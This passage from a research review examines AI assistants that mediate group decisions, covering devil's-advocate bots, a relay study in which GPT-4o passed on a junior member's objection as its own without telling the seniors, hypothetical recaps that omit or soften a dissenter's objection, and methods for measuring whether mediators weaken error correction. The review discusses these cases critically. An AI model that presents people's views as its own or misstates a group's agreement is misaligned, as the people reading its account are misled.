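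How the agents persuaded people still matters for groups whose question has a right answer. Human members may make different mistakes, which can partly cancel out or at least start an argument. Several copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake and keep repeating it. If three members of the hiring panel each sent an AI agent in their place, and all three agents praised Hall's experience, Ruth would face an apparent majority of three that might represent closer to one independent judgement.

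## Assistants that raise, relay or display disagreement

Córdova and colleagues' experiment did not show whether the benefit came from GPT-5's arguments against a group's favourite. Other researchers have built systems that deal mainly with disagreement. Some argue against the group's choice, some pass on objections that members would rather not make openly, and some show a group where its members disagree.

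### An AI that argues the other side

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with GPT-3.5, a model several generations behind today's. The 350 participants, in 120 groups of two or three, predicted whether real criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, then saw one from an AI model called RiskComp. The group discussed the case, everyone predicted again, and the majority's answer became the group's. The researchers deliberately made RiskComp flawed by removing Black defendants with few earlier offences from its training data.

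Some groups had no critic. In the others, GPT-3.5 challenged either RiskComp's prediction or the majority's first opinion, and it either posted three questions at the start or took part throughout. The version that took part throughout classified each message as analysis of the case or something else, then checked whether the analysis supported the view it was challenging. It wrote a sentence or two challenging the reasoning only if the analysis supported that view.

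Of the four critics, only the one that attacked RiskComp and took part throughout significantly improved accuracy. The evidence is weak (p = .047). With four independent comparisons, at least one result this strong would occur by chance nearly a fifth of the time. Neither critic of the majority's opinion made a significant difference.

That is disappointing for error correction, because a group like Ruth's hiring panel mainly needs protection from its own majority. Chiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 couldn't argue persuasively against the majority, or that its attacks shook people's confidence and made them less willing to talk. Some groups stopped answering the critic when it repeated itself, and one member wrote, "Let the devil dance by its own." People may also give up a machine's opinion more readily than their own.

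The groups with the successful critic also wrote about 200 more words than groups without one, and enjoyed the experience less. They rated their own performance lower than any other groups rated theirs, and found their teammates' information less useful (3.8 out of 5, against 4.4 without a critic). Satisfaction was a poor indicator of accuracy, as it was in the structured debates of the 1980s.

An AI can also supply missing arguments without attacking anyone's view. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments in which about 4,400 people discussed, in groups of four or five, whether healthcare should use AI. The researchers compiled a list of arguments from a survey of 66 experts. Two, five and eight minutes into each discussion, their ArgumentBot compared the chat with the list, picked an argument that nobody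 had mentioned and posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered".

In the first experiment, groups with the bot mentioned 16.2 distinct arguments on average, compared with 14.7 in groups without it. In the second, groups with the bot averaged between 16.2 and 17.4, depending on how the researchers labelled it, compared with 15.4 in groups without it. However, people in the second experiment felt they had less opportunity to take part when the bot was present, and with most labels they found the discussion less representative of different views. The question the groups discussed has no right answer, so the experiments can't show whether a wider range of arguments leads to better judgements.

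Like GPT-5 with its list of criteria, ArgumentBot also depends on somebody having listed the right points in advance.

Written instructions may provide some of the same benefit as an AI that raises objections. Han and Martelaro (2026), in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration*, asked 45 design students to improve a website where residents report problems such as potholes. Some students faced an AI agent that raised objections on behalf of residents and city staff, in a deliberately adversarial tone. Others only read instructions for imagining such objections. Both groups reported more reconsideration and made more improvements than students who reflected without help. The agent's main advantage over the instructions was that students generated and discarded more ideas. The students worked alone on a task with no correct answer, so the study provides little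 evidence about whether a group would catch a mistake.

### Do people discount an AI's objection?

An AI's objection counts as assigned dissent, because a prompt tells the model what to attack. Chiang and colleagues hoped that a language model might offer "genuine opposing viewpoints", but they named the target in their prompts. Nemeth's experiments suggest that an argument loses much of its benefit when people know somebody asked for it. An AI may have one advantage over a human devil's advocate, because it has no standing in the group to lose. Nobody seems to have repeated Nemeth's experiments using an AI as the dissenter.

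The evidence on whether people discount AI objections is mixed. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with senior and junior participants, one senior member said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), pairs of people who had already agreed often argued with an AI participant for several turns, then gave up and moved it out of the conversation. In Chen and colleagues' shape-describing game, people were also wary at first of wording they thought came from an AI.

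But Vuk and colleagues found no significant difference between bots labelled as AI and unlabelled bots. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), 200 people discussed disputed policies in Hebrew with either a person or an AI, and both changed participants' opinions to a similar extent.

These results may be consistent if people care less about an AI's approval than a person's but still consider its reasons. *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reviews earlier research and separates two kinds of influence. *Informational influence* works because people think somebody knows something they don't, and *normative influence* works because people want others to accept them. Computers and robots reliably exert informational influence but only sometimes exert normative influence. If language models are similar, a group will probably take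 an AI's objection seriously when it contains a reason that members can assess, and ignore it when it only states disagreement.

That would make an AI a poor substitute for the human ally who makes it easier for others to speak up in Asch's experiments. It may still offer some comfort. One junior in Lee and colleagues' study said that once the AI disagreed too, "I felt like I wasn't the only one who stood out."

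Adding a dissenting AI can also make decisions worse. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people made predictions after seeing advice from a panel of AI models. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to follow the panel. But in two of the tasks, relying on the panel improved people's accuracy more when all the models agreed. An assistant that always objects could therefore lead a group to abandon a correct answer.

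In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people each chat with three AI agents. On factual questions, people changed their opinions fastest and most when all three agents opposed them, and least when one opposed them and two agreed. Some dismissed the agreeable agents as "yes-men" and trusted the dissenter more. When two agents switched sides one after the other, people became more confident, although the switching added no evidence. The experiment didn't measure whether any of these changes brought people closer to the truth.

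### An AI that passes on a member's objection

Ruth has a better objection than any an AI could invent, but she may be afraid to voice it. Lee and colleagues built their relay for group members in her position. They put 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups and randomly assigned three people in each to be "seniors" and one to be the "junior". Each group had 20 minutes to choose a team leader to promote and another 20 to choose a contractor to hire. The seniors' instructions stressed the company's stability, while the junior's stressed bold results, so the junior usually preferred a different option. The seniors would also decide whether the junior deserved a bonus.

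Every group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, it also relayed, as its own, messages that the junior sent it through a private channel the seniors did not know about. The researchers mixed the two kinds of message because, with an ordinary anonymous suggestion box, the others learn that somebody disagrees, and in a group of four they can easily guess who.

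The relay made juniors feel worse, as these averages from Lee and colleagues show:

| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree (1 to 7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised (1 to 7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process (1 to 7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments alone made juniors feel more satisfied and less marginalised, but no safer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reported a similar improvement in 12 groups in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*. The juniors' scores in that paper match the counterargument scores in the 2026 paper, so the two papers probably describe the same groups and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

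The relay's effect on participation is less certain than its effect on safety. Juniors typed more with it but sent no more messages, and the increase in typing was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The drop in safety was statistically significant (p < .001), although only 12 juniors used the relay.

Interviews suggest that the relay backfired because it made authentic dissent look like assigned dissent, and seniors gave less weight to messages they thought came from an AI. Juniors were bothered less when the group ignored the AI's own counterargument than when it ignored an argument of their own that it had relayed. One said she had expected her opinion to get more recognition if the AI put it forward, and felt "a little intimidated" when that didn't happen. Others complained that they had to wait for the AI's next turn or that its version sounded too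 formal.

Neither assistant appears to have changed what groups decided. In their paper on minority support, Lee and Lee report that 80% of decisions across all conditions followed the seniors' preference. The tasks had no correct option and the seniors outnumbered the junior three to one, so this figure isn't an error rate. But it does show that an assistant can improve the atmosphere of a discussion without giving the dissenter much influence over the decision.

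A relay might work better for Ruth, because her colleagues could check the licensing register no matter who told them about the suspension. Whether it does depends on how the assistant paraphrases her message. Lee and colleagues designed their assistant to sympathise with the majority's view before offering a gentle counterargument, often as a question. If it turned Ruth's message into "Hall interviewed very well, but have we thought about licensing?", it would protect her identity but soften her point so much that the panel might miss it. Nobody seems to have tested a relay on a hidden-profile task, which would show whether the facts reach the group.

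Lee and colleagues recommend letting the sender preview the paraphrase, edit it and choose when it goes out. The assistant could also label the message as coming from an anonymous member, since several participants said they might have paid more attention to a message from a human. On a panel of four, however, that label would nearly identify Ruth.

Some systems speak for people who aren't there. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where an AI agent interviews its user and then writes opinions and ranks statements for them in discussions that the user may never see. Opinions within a discussion were more similar to each other when agents wrote them from memory (a similarity score of 0.745) than when they wrote them after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

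Only 33 opinions followed an interview, and the users who chose one may have differed from those who didn't, so the gap could have other causes. The gap still suggests that an agent with little information falls back on what the model would usually write. An agent speaking for Ruth would mention the licence only if she had told it about the suspension.

### An AI that shows where people differ

Polis, an online tool that Taiwan's government has often used, displays disagreement without asking anyone to argue. Connor's *Computing consensus* (2026) explains how it works. Participants submit comments of up to 140 characters on a topic, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass, but can't reply. The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. It then uses standard statistical methods to place people with similar votes close together and sort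 them into opinion groups. Finally, it picks out the comments that won the most agreement in each group. None of this requires a language model, although the developers have experimented with adding one.

Suppose three managers and three pharmacists at the hospital, including Ruth, used Polis to discuss the appointment, and voted like this:

| Comment | Managers | Pharmacists |
|---|---|---|
| The new chief needs management experience | 3 agree | 3 disagree |
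| A strong clinical record matters most | 3 disagree | 3 agree |
| We need somebody in post by June | 3 agree | 3 agree |
| The board has suspended Hall's licence | 3 pass | 1 agree, 2 pass |

Polis would show two groups that disagree about experience and agree about June. A joint statement might have hidden that split. But the comment about the licence would hardly affect the result, because most people can't vote on a fact they don't know. Somebody may still read the comment and check the register. Polis is therefore better at showing differences of opinion than at drawing attention to unshared information.

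Researchers disagree about what Polis displays. Low and colleagues say it shows disagreement, unlike systems such as the Habermas Machine, which produce one consensus statement. Connor argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus", because votes on separate comments don't show that people have worked out a shared view. A Dutch civic association gave up on Polis after one trial. Its leader saw "no substantive connections" between the comments that the software presented as consensus. Connor studied the developers' public statements and media coverage, not the quality of decisions. Both descriptions can be right, because Polis uses the same votes to produce a map of opinion groups and a list of comments that all the groups like. If organisers publish only the list, readers can't see where the groups disagree.

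Another approach is to publish several statements that represent the group in proportion. Low and colleagues credit Fish and colleagues (2025) with the theory behind this approach. The usual idea is that if n people will receive k statements, any bloc of n/k people who share a view can claim one. With 1,000 employees and five statements, a bloc needs 200 people, so a large minority can't be left out. But an employee who alone knows about the suspension would need 199 others to be sure of a statement. On the panel of four, Ruth could be sure of one only if there were four statements.

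A *minority report* attaches an objection and its reasons to the main summary, however few people share the objection, much as many courts publish dissenting opinions alongside their judgments. The panel's recap could end, "One member reports that the licensing board suspended Hall's licence in April. The panel has not checked the register." The hospital director, who wasn't in the discussion, would then see the objection. If the panel hired Hall anyway and a problem came up later, the record would show where to look.

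Minority reports can also fail, because readers may skip them and a group may feel that it has dealt with an objection by writing it down. No experiment seems to have tested whether AI-written minority reports help readers catch mistakes, or measured the accuracy of decisions made with Polis or with proportional sets of statements.

### When an assistant should preserve disagreement

Despite these gaps, there is a good case for preserving disagreement by default whenever people will read an AI's text instead of the original messages, as with recaps and joint statements. Readers can't consider an objection that the AI leaves out, and dismissing a trivial one takes only a few seconds.

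Making this the default matters because, as Lee and Lee point out, organisations where dissenters most need support may be the least likely to adopt it. A chair who likes Hall has little reason to switch on a minority report. User ratings won't correct this, because, as Enríquez and colleagues note, people may prefer validation and agreement to challenge and productive disagreement.

One argument against this default is that it creates false balance. If a recap gives a mistaken objection as much space as the evidence against it, a settled question looks open. The assistant can reduce this risk by stating how many people objected, why they objected and whether anyone checked the objection. If the panel had looked in the register and found Hall's licence in order, the recap should include that.

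A more serious problem is that recording an objection can expose the dissenter. Leaving out Ruth's name would help in a large organisation but not on a panel of four. One solution is to record the check instead of the objection, for example, "Before the offer goes out, confirm that Hall's licence is current." This softens Ruth's position by hiding how strongly she objects, but it keeps the step that would correct the error. Ruth bears the risk, so she should choose between the two versions.

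A summary of 1,000 opinions can't include every objection. The assistant should select objections by what would follow if they were true, rather than by how many people support them. It should include an objection that would reverse the decision and that somebody could check in five minutes, even if only one person raised it. An AI will sometimes judge this badly, so readers also need an easy way to reach the original comments.

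### When it should look for disagreement

Looking for objections that nobody has raised takes more time than preserving existing ones, and it can produce doubts that no member holds.

Suppose an assistant privately asks each of the four panel members what might disqualify Hall, and each spends five minutes answering, for a total of 20 minutes. If a wrong appointment would waste 300 hours of the hospital's time, asking the question saves time overall if it prevents a wrong appointment more than once in every 900 uses. For a routine decision that takes an hour to reverse, it would have to prevent a mistake more than once in every three uses. These figures are invented, and they leave out false alarms, in which the hospital loses a good candidate because of a baseless doubt.

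An assistant should therefore look hardest for disagreement when a mistake would be serious or difficult to undo, and when a group has agreed before sharing much evidence. Like a human devil's advocate, it adds less when someone is already objecting.

Asking members privately for their views is probably a better first step than having the AI raise counterarguments, because only a member can supply a fact the AI has never seen. If the assistant asks before the discussion starts, members also answer without knowing what the others think. The AI's own objections make more sense as a fallback when no member has anything to add. This order follows from the difference between authentic and assigned dissent, but no experiment has compared the two steps directly.

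The group has to respond to disagreement whether an assistant raises, relays or displays it. Lee and colleagues suggest that a group should acknowledge each counterpoint before finalizing a decision, for instance with a short reply from every member. One question that everyone must answer is likely to achieve more than an assistant that posts criticism every few minutes until people learn to ignore it.

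### When a softer tone is right

Softening tone is right when hostility would keep people from listening, as long as the writer sees and approves the new wording. That wording must keep her claim, her reason, how sure she is and what she wants the group to do. "We can't hire Hall. The board suspended his licence in April, and I checked the register on Tuesday" contains no accusation and is no weaker than Ruth's original. Since polishing tends to remove signs of how strongly people feel, an assistant could also suggest that the writer say so directly, for example, "I would vote against any offer until we resolve this."

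Sometimes the tone is part of the evidence. If an employee complains that a manager shouts at staff, an assistant that softens the manager's quoted words removes the substance of the complaint. Some messages are so abusive that a moderator has good reason to hold them back. The system should still pass on any factual claim in such a message, or ask the author to resend it without the abuse.

Some assistants that raise objections also soften their own tone. Córdova and colleagues told GPT-5 to challenge the consensus "gently but clearly" in no more than 75 words, and to stick to factual differences between the candidates. Han and Martelaro chose a harsher tone because the professional designers they consulted thought criticism should be somewhat sharp. Neither study compared gentle and harsh versions of the same criticism, so the best tone for an AI's objections remains unknown.

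### What developers' policies imply

The companies that build the underlying models publish general rules for how the models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and a person's instructions are normally the best evidence of what they want.

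In a group, these values can conflict. If the panel's chair asks for a short, positive recap, a model that follows the instruction closely might leave out Ruth's objection. Honesty and transparency are reasons to include it, and so is human agency, because the director can't make a real choice without knowing about the licence.

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". This is close to the distinction between softening tone and softening position. Under the constitution, arguing a side at a user's request doesn't count as lying, so an AI that openly plays devil's advocate raises no problem. Lee and colleagues' relay is harder to defend, because it depends on the AI presenting a member's opinion as its own to people who don't know about the arrangement.

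The constitution's honesty rules cover what Claude itself asserts. When Claude polishes a message that Ruth will send under her own name, the assertion is hers, and the rules don't specify how much Claude may weaken her objection. A recap, though, is the assistant's own account of what happened. "The panel agreed that Hall is the strongest candidate" would be false if Ruth had objected, however diplomatic it sounded. If the chair insisted on leaving out her objection, the assistant could honestly list the next steps without claiming that everyone agreed, and it could warn the chair that the director won't learn about the licence.

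## How to measure whether a mediator weakens error correction

Rules like these can keep an assistant from writing a false recap, but they can't show whether groups using it catch more or fewer mistakes. Most studies of AI mediators instead report how satisfied people were, how closely they agreed, or how fair they found the process. A mediator could do well on all three even if its groups made worse decisions.

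### Why ratings and agreement are not enough

Groups that feel they work well together may make more mistakes. Kellogg School of Management's *Embracing the ‘socially distinct’ outsider* (2009) describes an experiment where a newcomer joined groups of fraternity or sorority members about five minutes into a problem. Groups with a newcomer from their own house reported working well together but were less likely to find the right answer. Groups with a newcomer from a rival house felt less effective but did significantly better. *The Pain is Worth the Gain*, a paper on the same question, adds that members who sided with a newcomer from their own house felt validated but performed worse than those who didn't.

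A group's level of agreement is weak evidence of whether a mediator has weakened its error correction. In *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, people who discussed their estimates online became more accurate and also agreed more. Agreement and accuracy also rose together in Córdova and colleagues' experiment. But slightly more of the human groups that Shao analysed agreed on a wrong answer than on the right one.

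Ratings of fairness have a different problem because people can only judge what they see. The hospital director might find the recap of the hiring panel's meeting clear and balanced because he doesn't know that it omits Ruth's objection. Ruth would rate it badly, but hers is only one of five ratings.

A civil, well-argued discussion doesn't guarantee good reasoning. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) reports on groups of five AI agents that discussed 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. Their discussions scored 2.94 out of 4 for qualities such as respect and justification, close to the 2.98 for discussions among people at a European event. But the agents' gain on the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures how consistently a group reasons, was only about 30% of the gain in the human assemblies. Flechtner has a similar doubt about the Habermas Machine. Participants' rankings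 show that they liked its statements, but not whether they reasoned their way to common ground or were given wording that nobody minded.

### Correction and corruption rates

To find out whether a mediator affects error correction, researchers need to know who was right before the discussion and who was right after it. Two rates then summarise what happened:

- The **correction rate** is the share of groups that were wrong before and right after, out of all the groups that were wrong before.
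- The **corruption rate** is the share of groups that were right before and wrong after, out of all the groups that were right before.

Suppose 100 groups use mediator A and another 100 use mediator B. In each set, the majority privately favours a wrong option in 60 groups and the right one in 40. The numbers are invented:

| | Mediator A | Mediator B |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous after discussion | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
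| Wrong before, right after | 24 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Correction rate | 40% | 20% |
| Right before, wrong after | 6 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Corruption rate | 15% | 45% |
| Groups that were right, before and after | 40, then 58 | 40, then 34 |

Mediators A and B produce the same amount of agreement, and 30 groups change their answer with each. But the number of groups with the right answer rises by 18 with A and falls by 6 with B.

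The net effect also depends on how many groups start out wrong:

change in share right = (share wrong before × correction rate) − (share right before × corruption rate)

For A, this is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.18. If only 10 of the 100 groups had started out wrong, at the same two rates, A would have corrected 4 groups and corrupted 13 or 14. A improves the total only when more than about 27% of groups start out wrong. Nearly every group does in a hidden-profile task, so researchers who test mediators only on these tasks could miss that a mediator talks people out of right answers, because it has little chance to do so.

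Researchers also need to test groups without a mediator, because ordinary discussion changes minds too. If 50% of the groups that started out wrong corrected themselves without AI, and a smaller share did with mediator A, then mediator A would weaken error correction even though its groups improved.

In *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) calculated both rates for individual members in 500 text chats about the Wason card task. Of the members who began with a wrong answer, 27.1% ended with the right one ("recovery"), and 19.6% of those who began with the right answer ended with a wrong one ("drift"). Few people solve this puzzle alone, so these similar rates can produce many more recoveries than drifts. In the 100 chats that Shao examined, about 11% of members began with the right answer. At that share, about 24 of every 100 people would move to the right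 answer and only 2 would move away from it.

Counting how many people changed their minds would miss this distinction. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compared the answers of AI panels with those of a single model on several sets of questions. When the two differed, the panel was correct 54% of the time on one set, 50% on another and 30% on a third. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) also separates changes by whether the model was initially right.

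Averages over all members can also hide what happens to someone like Ruth. Tak and colleagues therefore compared each group's average score after discussion with its best member's score before. The average rose in 64% of the human groups, but in 48% it ended below the best member's starting score. When only one member began with the right answer, it ended below that score in 53% of groups whose other members shared a wrong answer, and in 79% of groups whose members all gave different answers. The test is strict because a group falls short if even one member remains unconvinced.

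### What to record during the discussion

The two rates show whether a mediator helped or harmed. To find out how, researchers can follow an objection from the person who holds it to the final decision.

Researchers can start by counting how many unshared facts members mention. People have to do much of this work, or at least check it. Córdova and colleagues coded 3,655 messages by hand, and a second person independently coded 22% of the transcripts. Agreement between the two coders ranged from 0.66 to 0.79, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed least about which messages accepted a choice of candidate, so software meant to detect when members agree needs checking too.

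Alsobay and colleagues found that more facts don't always lead to better decisions. Decisions can also improve without many more facts. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, groups with private facilitators did better than groups without AI, although they revealed hardly any more hidden facts about the best candidate. But they repeated what everyone already knew only about half as often, after adjustment for how much they discussed.

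It also matters whether a fact stays in the discussion. For each card that only one member had picked at the start, Tak and colleagues recorded whether it ever appeared in an answer submitted during the discussion, and whether anybody's latest answer still included it. People almost always brought up such cards early. When a lone member with the best answer prevailed, somebody kept that member's cards in an answer throughout.

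The next step is to check whether objections survive into the summary. A simple measure is the share of objections raised in the discussion that a reader can find in the summary. If the panel raised ten objections and the summary included eight, the survival rate would be 80%, but that figure would be misleading if one of the missing two was about the licence. Independent judges should therefore decide, before they see the summary, which objections would change the decision if they were true. Researchers can then report the survival rate for those objections separately. A stance preservation rate would show whether the surviving objections sound as strong as the people who raised them intended. Scores for how well a text represents minority views can also check the summary as a whole.

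Researchers can measure compliance by comparing public votes with a secret ballot. If a mediator raises public agreement and widens the gap between public and secret votes, it has made members go along without persuading them.

A study should compare members' confidence with their accuracy. Suppose that before a discussion, members are on average 60% sure of their answers, and 50% of the answers are right. Afterwards they are 85% sure, and 55% are right. The discussion has made them slightly more accurate, but their overconfidence has grown from 10 percentage points to 30.

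Overconfidence can make it harder for a group to correct itself later. In *The Cost of Collaboration*, people working in pairs gave less weight to other people's estimates than people working alone, because the pairs were more confident in their own. The pairs were no better at judging whose estimate was more accurate. Researchers could test this directly by showing each group new evidence after it decides and recording whether it reconsiders.

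### An experiment that would answer the question

No experiment has yet given groups the same objection in different wordings and checked whether they corrected their mistake. It could work as follows.

Each group has four members and a task with a known answer. Three members discuss it live by text, and the fourth sends comments in advance. The researchers first ask other people to read the fourth member's information and write what they would tell the group. This gives the researchers a set of sincere objections, perhaps 20, so the result won't depend on one person's wording. With the writers' permission, they prepare each objection in four versions. Ruth's would look like this:

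| Condition | What the group reads |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | "Did anyone actually check this man? The board suspended his licence in April. We cannot hire him." |
| Softened in tone | "One thing to flag: the board suspended Hall's licence in April, so we cannot hire him." |
| Softened in position | "One thing to flag: the board suspended Hall's licence in April, so that may be worth another look." |
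| Omitted | Only the fourth member's other comments, which every group receives |

The first three versions all mention the suspension. If the third left it out, researchers couldn't tell whether the weaker wording or the missing fact made the difference. Before the experiment, independent readers should rate how hostile each version sounds and what position it expresses. The second version should sound less hostile than the first but express the same position. The third should be as polite as the second but express a weaker position.

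The researchers then randomly assign groups to versions, using each objection equally often in every condition. Members read their own information, then vote privately and state their confidence before seeing any messages. They discuss the options, make a public group decision and vote privately again.

Some objections should be mistaken. For example, an objection might cite the suspension of a pharmacist called Hall who turns out to be a different person. These objections go to groups that start with the right answer, to measure the corruption rate. Without them, a mediator that made every objection as forceful as possible would score best.

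Comparing the first two versions would show whether removing hostility helps or harms error correction. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of weakening the position while keeping the tone polite, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether a weakened objection is better than none. If softening harms error correction by making the objection look minor, the third version should have a lower correction rate than the second. If people listen more to a kinder message, the second should have a higher rate than the first.

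At least some of the test tasks should require group members to weigh several facts, as in the airline-pilot experiment. If a single fact settles the answer, groups may correct themselves however the disagreement is worded.

This design can't show whether an AI makes people more willing to object, because every objection already exists. A second experiment would have to put the potential objector in the live discussion, give half the groups the AI tool, and count how often the objector speaks up and how often the group ends up right.

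### How many groups it would take

The number of groups depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. Cohen's h is a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, p₁ and p₂:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists, and use a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The number of groups in each condition is then approximately:

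n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ h²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| Size of effect (h) | Example of a change in the correction rate | Groups per condition | Groups in all four conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 33% to 57% | About 65 | About 260 |
| 0.2 | 50% to 60% | About 390 | About 1,560 |

The larger effect comes from Córdova and colleagues' study of AI facilitation. It is probably larger than the effect to expect here, because they compared an active facilitator with none, whereas this experiment changes the wording of one message. Small studies that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate it. With their 46 groups per condition, an experiment has only about a 65% chance of detecting an effect of 0.49 between two conditions.

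An effect of 0.2 is a safer target. Testing all three comparisons with a stricter threshold, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, would raise the number of groups per condition to about 520, or about 1,560 in total. With three live members in each group, that is about 4,680 people, fewer than took part in the Habermas Machine experiments. These figures cover only the correction rate, and measuring the corruption rate equally well would take as many groups again. The researchers would also need some spare groups, because not every group will start out wrong or right as planned.

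The calculation counts each group as one result because members of the same group influence each other. Counting three people who talked for an hour as three independent results would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

A smaller experiment could easily mislead people into thinking that softening is harmless, because it could find no significant difference even if softening caused a large drop in error correction. With 65 groups per condition and correction rates near 50%, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points. With 390 groups per condition, it is about 7 points.

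### Planting errors

Many real decisions have no known right answer, but the information behind them can still contain mistakes. Suppose a town council is choosing between a park and a library. Researchers could change the library's yearly running cost from £400,000 to £40,000 in the briefing papers and give only one councillor the correct figure. They could then see whether the councillor objects, whether the mediator passes the objection on, and which figure the final report uses. The researchers would have to reveal the error before the council votes.

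Researchers already use planted errors to test AI systems that review scientific papers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Groups of people may behave differently, but the result is a reason to include missing information among the planted errors, since a mediator that drops an objection also removes information.

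Litvak didn't measure false positives, so a system that flagged everything as wrong would have scored perfectly. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both missed errors and false positives. Its AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, and when people examined 316 problems it had flagged in other papers, 83% were real. A group experiment can measure false positives by counting how often members reject a correct figure.

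Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the mistakes people really make. *To Err Is Human* found 67% of planted mistakes in mathematics and formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references, so the choice of errors affects the score. Several errors in one document might also interfere with each other. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put four errors in each paper and tested whether a blatant one drew attention away from the rest. Reviewers detected 45% of errors when the worst of the other three was blatant and 50% when it was clear, a difference that could be chance. The study had no papers with only one error for comparison. Planting a single error in each group's papers would avoid any such interference.

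### Forecasts that later resolve

Another option is to ask a group to predict something that can be checked later. Before and after its discussion, the hiring panel could privately estimate the chance that Hall will still be in the job a year later. If he isn't, a move from 80% to 40% was a correction, and the reverse was a corruption.

The *Brier score* measures the error of such a forecast as (p − outcome)², where p is the probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If Hall leaves, a forecast of 80% scores 0.64 and a forecast of 40% scores 0.16.

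Researchers can measure the effects of working in a group by scoring forecasts. Mellers describes a tournament on world events in which training in probability, working in teams and grouping the best forecasters together all improved accuracy. Forecasters became better *calibrated*, so events they called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time. Their *resolution* also improved, meaning they better separated events that would happen from those that wouldn't. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) cites other studies in which deliberation improved the forecasts of human expert teams. A similar tournament could randomly assign some teams a mediator that softens disagreement.

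An event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five, so one forecast is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. A fair test needs many questions and may take months or years. A group's own decision can also make a forecast impossible to check. If the panel rejects Hall, nobody learns how long he would have stayed. Forecasts about events outside the group's control avoid this problem, but they may not resemble the decisions the group usually makes.

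### The Deliberative Reason Index

Some disputes are mostly about values, and no later event will show who was right. Political scientists have developed the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) for these disputes. It measures whether people's preferences fit their reasons consistently across the group. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) applied it to 19 deliberative forums.

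One was a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. Before and after the deliberation, participants privately rated how much they agreed with statements such as "The most important use of the Bloomfield Track is for tourism". Each time, they also ranked five options, from sealing the road to closing it.

For every pair of participants, the researchers calculated how similar their ratings were and how similar their rankings were. If two people share most of their concerns, they should rank the options in much the same way. If their concerns differ, their rankings should differ by a similar amount. In the simple form that Flechtner gives, the index is:

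DRI = 1 − 2 × the average gap between the two correlations

Three people form three pairs. Suppose the first pair's ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.5, a gap of 0.1. If the other two gaps are 0.2 and 0.3, the average gap is 0.2 and the DRI is 0.6. A group with no gaps would score 1, even if its members disagreed completely about what to do.

On the rainforest jury, the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49. Niemeyer and colleagues think political campaigning had divided people who shared many concerns, and that deliberation helped them see this. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums.

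The index could detect superficial agreement produced by an AI mediator. If a joint statement persuades everyone to back the same option while their concerns remain as far apart as before, the gaps should grow and the score should fall. The index would be less useful if a mediator made people conform in both their concerns and their preferences, because that would raise the score. Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity didn't explain their results, since people answered in private and those who still disagreed also became more consistent.

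More fundamentally, the index doesn't measure whether beliefs are true. If the whole panel wrongly believed that Hall had a licence, its members could still reason from that belief with perfect consistency. A high DRI therefore can't show that a group has corrected an error.

Low-quality answers can also produce a high score. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026) simulated people who answered at random and found average scores of about 0.39 for groups of 30 and 0.68 for groups of 100. This happens because the formula treats two correlations near zero as consistent, even though neither means anything. Veri proposes giving less weight to correlations below 0.2, which lowers the random scores to 0.13 and −0.09. In five real cases, the change made little difference to the conclusions. The simulations compared two halves of each group instead of pairs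 of people, so these exact figures may not apply to the simpler formula. Researchers should still check what random answers would score in their own study.

### Why simulated groups are a poor substitute

Having language models play the group members would be cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. Shao tested whether such groups behave like human ones by replaying 100 of the Wason discussions with AI agents.

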